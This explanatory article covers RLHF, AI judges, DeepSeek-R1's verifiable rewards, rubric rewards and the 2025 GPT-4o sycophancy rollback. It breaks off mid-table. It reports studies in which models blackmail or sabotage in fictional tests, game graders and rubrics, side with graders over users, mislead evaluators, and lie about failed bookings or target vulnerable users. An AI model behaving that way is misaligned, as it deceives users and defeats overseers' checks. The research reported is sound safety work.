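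*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) singles it out as especially worrying because it can directly undermine an evaluation. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that it is hard to measure, since a judge may rate its own text higher because the text really is better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence for a broader explanation, that judges favour any text they find predictable. In Constitutional AI, one model writes both answers, so favouring that model would not help either answer, but favouring predictable text could still push training towards conventional wording.

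Human annotators are not a neutral standard either. Fake references and elaborate formatting sway both people and AI judges, according to work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*.

### Measuring the errors and keeping some human labels

Researchers can retest an AI judge under controlled conditions, which is an advantage over a human judge, who might remember the first version of an answer. For example, researchers can pad an answer without adding information, or remove the name of the model that wrote it, and see whether the verdict changes. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for such biases. It lists biases such as overlooking faulty reasoning when the conclusion is correct, and scoring the same text differently when a well-known model's name appears.

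A small human sample can then show how far the judge differs from people. Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. People label 500 of these pairs and prefer the longer answer in 58%, while the judge prefers it in 70% of the same 500. The judge therefore picks the longer answer about 12 percentage points more often than people do. If the two disagree on a quarter of the 500 pairs, the standard error of this difference is about 2 points, which is precise enough to justify a correction. Liu, Shi and Sun describe recent work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and proves that the combination recovers human preferences under certain conditions.

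Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues used both to train a summarisation model, people preferred its summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained with human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant. They suggested trying other combinations, such as training with AI feedback first and then collecting human comparisons of the improved model's answers. For medicine, law and employment, they recommended treating trained human experts' judgements as the standard.

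Human checks also have limits. Developers need new samples as the policy changes, and the people checking those samples can miss faults, as happened with the robot hand.

### Principles and AI feedback in 2026

AI feedback began with comparisons like these. Lambert describes how developers later also used it to evaluate models and to provide rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria.

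Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). The old one was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Anthropic says it uses the document at various stages of training. Claude also uses it to produce training data, including example responses and rankings of possible responses, so both halves of the 2022 method remain in some form.

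Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured the effect of one such step at Anthropic. In fictional scenarios that gave it the opportunity, Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime 22% of the time. The researchers trained it on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude wrote the responses, then rewrote them with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Training on the rewritten responses lowered the rate to 1%, while training on responses without the rewriting lowered it only to 19%.

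Anthropic still used RLHF, but its reward model did little to help with this problem. Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on responses to scenarios like those in the test. Selecting the responses with an AI judge lowered the rate only to 15%, and selecting them by the reward model's scores was even less effective. They think the reward model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such situations.

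OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluation, written mainly for people rather than the model. The Spec does not set out the training methods, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used GPT-5 Thinking to grade how well models' responses to 596 prompts complied with the Model Spec. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Because GPT-5 Thinking graded its own responses, self-preference may have contributed to its score, the highest of any model. People had checked the grading criteria by labelling sample responses and comparing their labels with the grader's verdicts. When the two disagreed, a reviewer determined whether the criteria, the grader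 or the human label was wrong.

Human data also remains part of OpenAI's training. The system card for GPT-5.6 lists information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists synthetic data and human-generated text, which includes ordinary web pages. OpenAI does not say in either description how many preference labels came from people.

In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the detail in Anthropic's constitution for Claude but objects that it gives little information about how the company uses it in training. Outsiders can compare Claude's behaviour with the constitution, but without that information they cannot tell how much of the behaviour the constitution produced.

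## The return of programmed rewards: DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to solve mathematics and programming problems from rewards computed by a program. DeepSeek described the model in a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the work in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

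Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As in the boat race, an engineer writes the scoring rule, but a correct answer to a maths problem is much closer to what the engineer wants than points for hitting targets were.

### Two rules in place of a reward model

DeepSeek began with an experimental version called R1-Zero. Its starting point was DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had only learned to predict text. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer. Two rules scored the result:

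- *Accuracy.* In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.
- *Format.* The model earns a further reward for putting its reasoning between the markers.

The two rewards have equal weight, and neither depends on what the reasoning contains. Guo and colleagues also skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate human examples, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could discover. R1-Zero falls outside even the broad definition of RLHF, because no human judgement of its behaviour defined the objective.

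People still had to make the answers checkable. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 26,000 maths questions excluded proofs, which are difficult to check for correctness. Some programming contests do not publish their tests, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. The researchers used contestants' correct solutions to remove invalid tests and their faulty solutions to find tests that caught mistakes.

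### Scoring an answer against its group

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a value function to estimate what score to expect. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value function. The model writes several answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the expected score. If the rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

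$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the question is 17 × 24, the model writes four answers, and the format reward is also 0 or 1.

| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408, with markers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 408, without markers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 398, with markers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
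| 398, without markers | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Training makes every token of the top answer more likely and every token of the bottom one less likely. The middle two have no effect, although one is right and the other wrong, because correctness and formatting are weighted equally and both answers therefore receive the average reward.

Once the model always uses the markers, the format reward is the same for every answer and cancels out. The advantage is then largest in size for answers whose result is rare in their group, whether correct or wrong. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If three are correct, they get 0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73.

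If all the answers to a question are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's chance of success on each attempt and $G$ is the number of answers. With $p=0.1$ and eight answers, the probability is 43%. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question, which lowers it to 19% but doubles the text to generate.

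GRPO leaves out the value function, so it doesn't need a second network about as large as the model. That network would also have to predict the final score from a half-written answer, which is difficult when the model may later revise its first steps. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO but almost caught up after careful tuning. GRPO's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs fewer computing resources and less tuning.

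### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both of these final scores are far above the average of the human competitors.

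The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. No rule rewarded length or checking, so these habits presumably spread because they led to correct answers more often. But the word counts do not show whether the checks worked. Some of the growth in length came at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length and accuracy also jumped.

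The base model also contributed a great deal. Its training text included much mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

Guo and colleagues did not use a learned reward model for reasoning because, in their experience, such models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have required a lot of computing and complicated the process. Rule-based rewards allowed DeepSeek to use a very weak KL penalty and to replace the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point. Moving that far with a learned reward would have risked over-optimisation.

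### Where DeepSeek kept preference models

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model did less well at writing and open-ended questions. For the final model, R1, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked them.

DeepSeek also added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered programming performance, but the researchers kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. They could not have used an accuracy check to decide whether this trade-off was worthwhile.

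For general requests, R1 learned from two reward models. The helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, had judged each pair four times with the order of the responses randomised, so these preferences were AI feedback. The safety model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The table shows what the final stage changed.

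| Test | R1-Zero | Before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, correct answers | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended requests | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The large gains were on open-ended requests, which the accuracy rule did not cover. However, GPT-4 Turbo judged both tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the helpfulness data using Arena-Hard's own prompt format. R1 may therefore have learned in part to produce what this kind of judge rewards.

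### Is human judgement the weaker signal?

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that RLHF is barely reinforcement learning. He imagined training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, on people's impressions of board positions instead of on who won. He argued that those impressions could be misleading and that the program would soon find strange positions that the reward model mistakenly scored highly. Karpathy still considered RLHF useful, because people can choose the best of several poems more easily than write one.

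His second objection has good experimental support. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a reward model fitted to human preferences to train a language model to write stories. The reward kept rising, but the language model's score on a separate writing test peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end of training. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

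David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argued more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that when a rater scores an action without seeing its consequences, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the rater underestimates. Silver and Sutton therefore proposed *grounded* rewards, which come from what happens in the world, such as an exam result or a person's heart rate. A person can also supply a grounded reward, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good, whereas a rater's opinion of the recipe would not be grounded.

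The dispute is therefore more about whether to judge an action before or after its consequences than about whether a person or a program judges it. The person who watched the robot hand judged how a grasp looked, whereas a sensor under the object could have measured whether the hand had lifted it.

One reply is that most requests have no outcome that a program can check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is open-ended, including advice, explanations and creative writing. The consequences of advice may appear months later or never reach the developer, and there is no correct letter of condolence to compare a model's letter with.

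Another reply is that someone has to choose what to check. DeepSeek's researchers excluded proofs, set the weight of formatting and decided that readable reasoning was worth a small loss in performance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that both written and learned reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. If a fitness assistant's reward includes the number of steps a user takes, it may encourage someone with an injured ankle to keep walking. Silver and Sutton partly anticipated this problem and suggested letting the user's feedback determine which measurements the reward uses. People would then judge the choice of measurements instead of each answer.

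Checkable tasks can have loopholes too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in flaws, such as a poor measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. Language models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

The evidence favours verifiable rewards for tasks that have a definite answer and a sound way to check it. It does not show that these rewards can replace human judgement on other tasks, and DeepSeek did not try to use them that way.

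### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric combines features of both approaches. People or a language model write criteria for a good answer before training, a judge decides whether each answer meets them, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues proposed a version called Rubrics as Rewards.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use the scoring formula from HealthBench, a test of health advice:

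$$r=\frac{\text{sum of the weights of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

A rubric item with a negative weight marks a fault in the answer. The invented rubric and answers below are for a user who has twisted an ankle and cannot put any weight on it.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a prompt medical examination | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to rest and support the ankle until then | 3 | Yes | Yes |
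| Asks about numbness or visible deformity | 2 | No | Yes |
| Encourages walking despite the pain | −6 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 8/10 = 0.8 | −1/10 = −0.1 |

GRPO can then compare these rewards like any others. The weights depend on a human's or an AI's judgement of what matters. If the last criterion had a weight of −2, answer B would get a reward of 0.3 despite its dangerous advice.

Partial credit also helps when no answer in a group is fully correct. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, tested this on a model that rewrites questions to improve search results. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria, checked that a language model applied them as the experts had, and combined its scores with an automatic measure of search quality.

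With this reward, 44% of the groups contained answers with different scores, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. Training improved the model's search results by up to 6.7%. The method was meant for fields such as finance, but this test used general-knowledge questions.

Some requirements within an open-ended task are easy to check exactly. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric, an overall mark from a language model, and short programs that check requirements such as length. For a 200-word cover letter, a program would count the words, while the language model would judge whether the letter suited the job. Training on the combined reward raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 51.4 to 60.1 across five tests. Language models supplied both the rubrics and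 the judgements, so people did not have to compare answers.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model choose the better of two answers when the worse one had the more attractive style. It was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because GPT-5 had classified the rubrics partly by how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the other. Still, the result shows that the model followed bad rubrics even when it would have chosen correctly without them.

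### How models game a rubric

Motwani and colleagues used a fixed rubric to train a small model to write fiction. The model's reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. A judge that gives credit for "vivid imagery", for example, may keep giving credit as the model adds more images and the story gets worse.

Their remedy starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest. The judge also compares stories with one another instead of giving each an absolute score, so the standard rises as the model improves. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, the resulting model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained by the 2025 method. In a separate evaluation, people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5%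 of the time.

Baldo and colleagues kept the preference reward model and added a list of penalties that grew during training. Every five steps, a language model checked recent answers for suspicious habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and could add one penalty. In a counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose at first, as it did without penalties, and fell only after a penalty specifically covered that opening. Without penalties, the share reached about 60%.

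By the end of training, the penalties had raised the counselling score from 3.37 to 3.80 and the story-writing score from 54.8 to 60.5. Baldo and colleagues defend preference models, arguing that a rubric can reward only what its writers thought to include. They cite evidence that even psychiatrists agree poorly when rating language models' responses with the same rubric.

### How accurate does a verifier have to be?

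A verifier is the program or model that decides whether an answer meets the criteria. In September 2026 Plesner and colleagues tested how its errors affect training. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on health, legal and financial questions, using different language models as verifiers. Three more expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, graded the results and provided the standard for measuring each verifier's errors.

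The verifier that agreed best with the standard did not always produce the best model. On one set of health questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 and 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss agreed better with the standard. Gemma 4 26B, a much cheaper verifier, led to a score of 0.45. Averaged across all the tests, training with Gemma came within about one percentage point of the best result. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude.

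GRPO's relative scoring may explain part of this tolerance. If a verifier wrongly credits every answer in a group with meeting the same criterion, all the rewards rise equally and the advantages stay the same. An error does harm when it favours some answers over others. Plesner and colleagues note that their agreement measure does not distinguish between these two kinds of error, but they did not test which errors caused which results.

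Training with some verifiers lowered the models' scores. The smallest model ended well below its starting score when the verifier was LFM2 24B, which agreed poorly with the standard. The 8-billion-parameter model also ended below its starting score when the verifier was an untrained copy of itself, although that copy agreed with the standard about as well as Gemma did on the harder health questions. The study therefore does not establish how much verifier error is safe.

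The paper's evidence also doesn't fully support its title. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the training results, and a simpler rule for choosing a cheap verifier lost 6.2 points on one set of questions. "Error" here means disagreement with other language models, which may share the verifier's biases. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample.

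### What models learn about their graders

A model can earn a high reward by doing what the task requires, or by working out what the grader will approve of and doing that. The second approach is called *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because both approaches produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by training a model on invented documents stating that its grader preferred one behaviour while users or developers preferred another. They then measured how often the model followed each preference.

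The documents have to describe both the grader's preference and the users' preference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the accompanying paper, gives the example of a grader that prefers one way of writing a loop in code. If the documents mention only the grader, a model that adopts this style may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. If the documents also say that users prefer the opposite style, only the first explanation fits.

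Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader even against the wishes of the people it serves, although the evidence comes from a single run.

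*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for why such traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts. If they are spread evenly over 10 environments, a habit that works in only one can earn a reward up to 1,000 times. With 10,000 environments, that habit can earn a reward only once, while a strategy that works everywhere still has 10,000 chances.

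*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly predicts that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. The o3 experiment is consistent with this prediction but does not test it, because the researchers compared stages of training and did not vary the number of environments.

### Training in late 2026

The prediction matters because developers now train on far more environments and for much longer than DeepSeek did in 2025. Lambert compares the time graphics processors (GPUs) spent on initial training and on reinforcement learning for three models.

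| Model | Initial training, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 0.05 |
| Beam (Reflection AI), October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines), November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 |

The figure for Inkling's initial training is an estimate. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the actual computation, because much of the time goes into generating answers, which uses the processors less fully. Still, initial training's share is clearly falling. Lambert cites an estimate that it fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026.

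Verifiable rewards made much of this growth possible, because models can train against them much longer than against a preference model. Baldo and colleagues describe them as the standard for mathematics and code. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics with AI judges, often combined with programmed checks. Preference models remain useful for qualities that nobody can verify or fully describe, such as whether a reply to a distressed person is kind.

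## Reward from users' clicks: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users can rate an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, trained partly on a reward based on these clicks. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

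### What changed and what the tests showed

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, for such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added the click reward and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI then tested the combined model before release.

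| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but none of the tests that decided on a release measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | The users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but their worries were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

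The user trial was a weak check on the click reward because OpenAI judges such trials partly by clicks, along with side-by-side choices and how much people use the model. If users click in favour of flattering answers, a flattering model will do well in the trial too.

OpenAI followed the trial results rather than the testers' impressions. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

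OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer account of 2 May is more cautious about the cause. It states as fact that the update added the click reward, that the model became noticeably more sycophantic and that the tests missed this. For the cause, it gives only what OpenAI believed at the time, which was that the changes together had weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

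Neither account gives the weight of the click reward or reports retraining the model without it, which would have isolated its effect. The incident therefore does not show that the click reward alone caused the sycophancy, but it does show that tests based on users' approval can miss sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and announce even small updates along with their known limitations, and it planned a trial phase for volunteers. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users choose among several personalities.

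### How a small weight can reverse a ranking

A click records how someone feels just after reading an answer. A person whom ChatGPT encourages to quit their job may click thumbs up immediately and learn only months later whether the advice was good. The clicks also come only from people who choose to give them. Those people have usually written the question too, so they may already want a particular answer.

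*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes further biases in users' clicks on Meta's social chatbots. Users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model of their clicks favoured long answers over useful questions. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the model learned to score flattery highly.

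Such a bias can change what a chatbot learns. Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a business and asks the chatbot for an opinion. Answer A praises the idea but warns that the plan underestimates the costs, while answer B only praises it. The total reward is the main reward plus $w$ times the predicted probability of a thumbs up.

| | Answer A, with the warning | Answer B, praise only |
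|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Predicted probability of a thumbs up | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Total with $w=0.1$ | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Total with $w=0.2$ | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The ranking reverses once $w$ exceeds 0.08/0.50 = 0.16. It can also reverse at a lower weight if another change in the update makes the main reward penalize flattery less. Suppose such a change raises B's main reward to 0.66. A stays ahead with either this change or a click weight of 0.1 alone, but the two together put B ahead by 0.74 to 0.73. OpenAI suspected that changes that looked harmless in separate tests had combined in this way.

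Training then magnifies the small difference. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the model starts out giving A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.02, the main reward alone lowers B's share to about 2%. Adding the click reward with a weight of 0.2 raises B's share to 73%.

### Whether people's judgements reward agreement

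The example assumes that people prefer agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this preference in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

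In another experiment, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 preferred a sycophantic response to a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each sycophantic response as the most convincing of 4,096.

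Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. When it was used to pick the best of several answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 came to repeat users' mistakes more often and give more biased feedback on their work. It had already shown some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the effect can go either way. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees with probability $p$. Under the KL-penalised objective, optimisation changes that probability by

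$$p\,(1-p)\,\frac{m_1-m_0}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over the correcting answers, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Sycophancy increases if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a model which almost never agrees with the false belief changes little. In the example about the savings, if the original model had given answer B only 1% of the time, the click reward would have raised its share to 2.7% instead of 73%.

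With light optimisation, a reward learned from human comparisons favours agreement if agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average than correcting ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this depends on the average log-odds with which people prefer agreement. A few errors that nearly everyone rejects can therefore outweigh a mild general preference for agreement, even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

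Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to each of a set of factual questions, had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question, and scored the answers with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best answer from increasingly large sets, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

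They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a user who is wrong, and prove that the right penalty stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible. They have not trained a model this way, and the method needs a program that reliably detects agreement. They also conjecture that feedback makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since people may favour answers that match their own mistakes. Nobody has tested this, but clicks on a chatbot's answers do come from the person who wrote the prompt.

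### Answers that become more convincing but not more correct

People may also approve of a wrong answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes this mistake more common. One model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer or program came from a model before or after the training.

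The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter their own prompts and choose the better of two answers. For programming, the reward came from a program that checked whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

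| Reward used in training | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more correct. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they were not putting in less effort.

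When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But a chatbot's users are often in a hurry too, and a thumbs up doesn't show whether the user checked the answer or missed an error.

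### Different behaviour for different users

Paid annotators usually judge a conversation between the model and somebody else, so the model has no information about them. But a user who clicks has just been talking to the model, so the conversation may contain information about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn to exploit such information. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models.

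In one set of conversations, users asked the model to book something, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when the model reported it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs up if the model encouraged them. The model soon learned to do so, although its original safety training had taught it the opposite.

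The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second set respond this way, while the others rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Someone who checked a random sample of its conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it led to a subtler problem. The model tried to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, instead of lying about the booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase in either after training, and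 adding the safety examples improved the scores.

No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The study shows that training can produce such targeting if some users reward it, but not how many real users would. It also suggests that the sycophancy tests OpenAI promised need to cover the kinds of conversation in which users actually click.

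### The case for user feedback

Despite these problems, companies have good reasons to use their customers' reactions. The data costs nothing extra and keeps arriving as the model changes. It comes from people doing their own tasks, where the results affect them, whereas annotators work on tasks a company assigns. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that expert annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary users care about.

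Their experiment at Meta is the closest public test of a click reward. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a response, but only about 0.1% of responses receive one. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it as a reward alongside those for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). They gave three versions of the chatbot to different groups of users, with at least a million prompts per group.

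| Weight of the Love reward | Change in Love reactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
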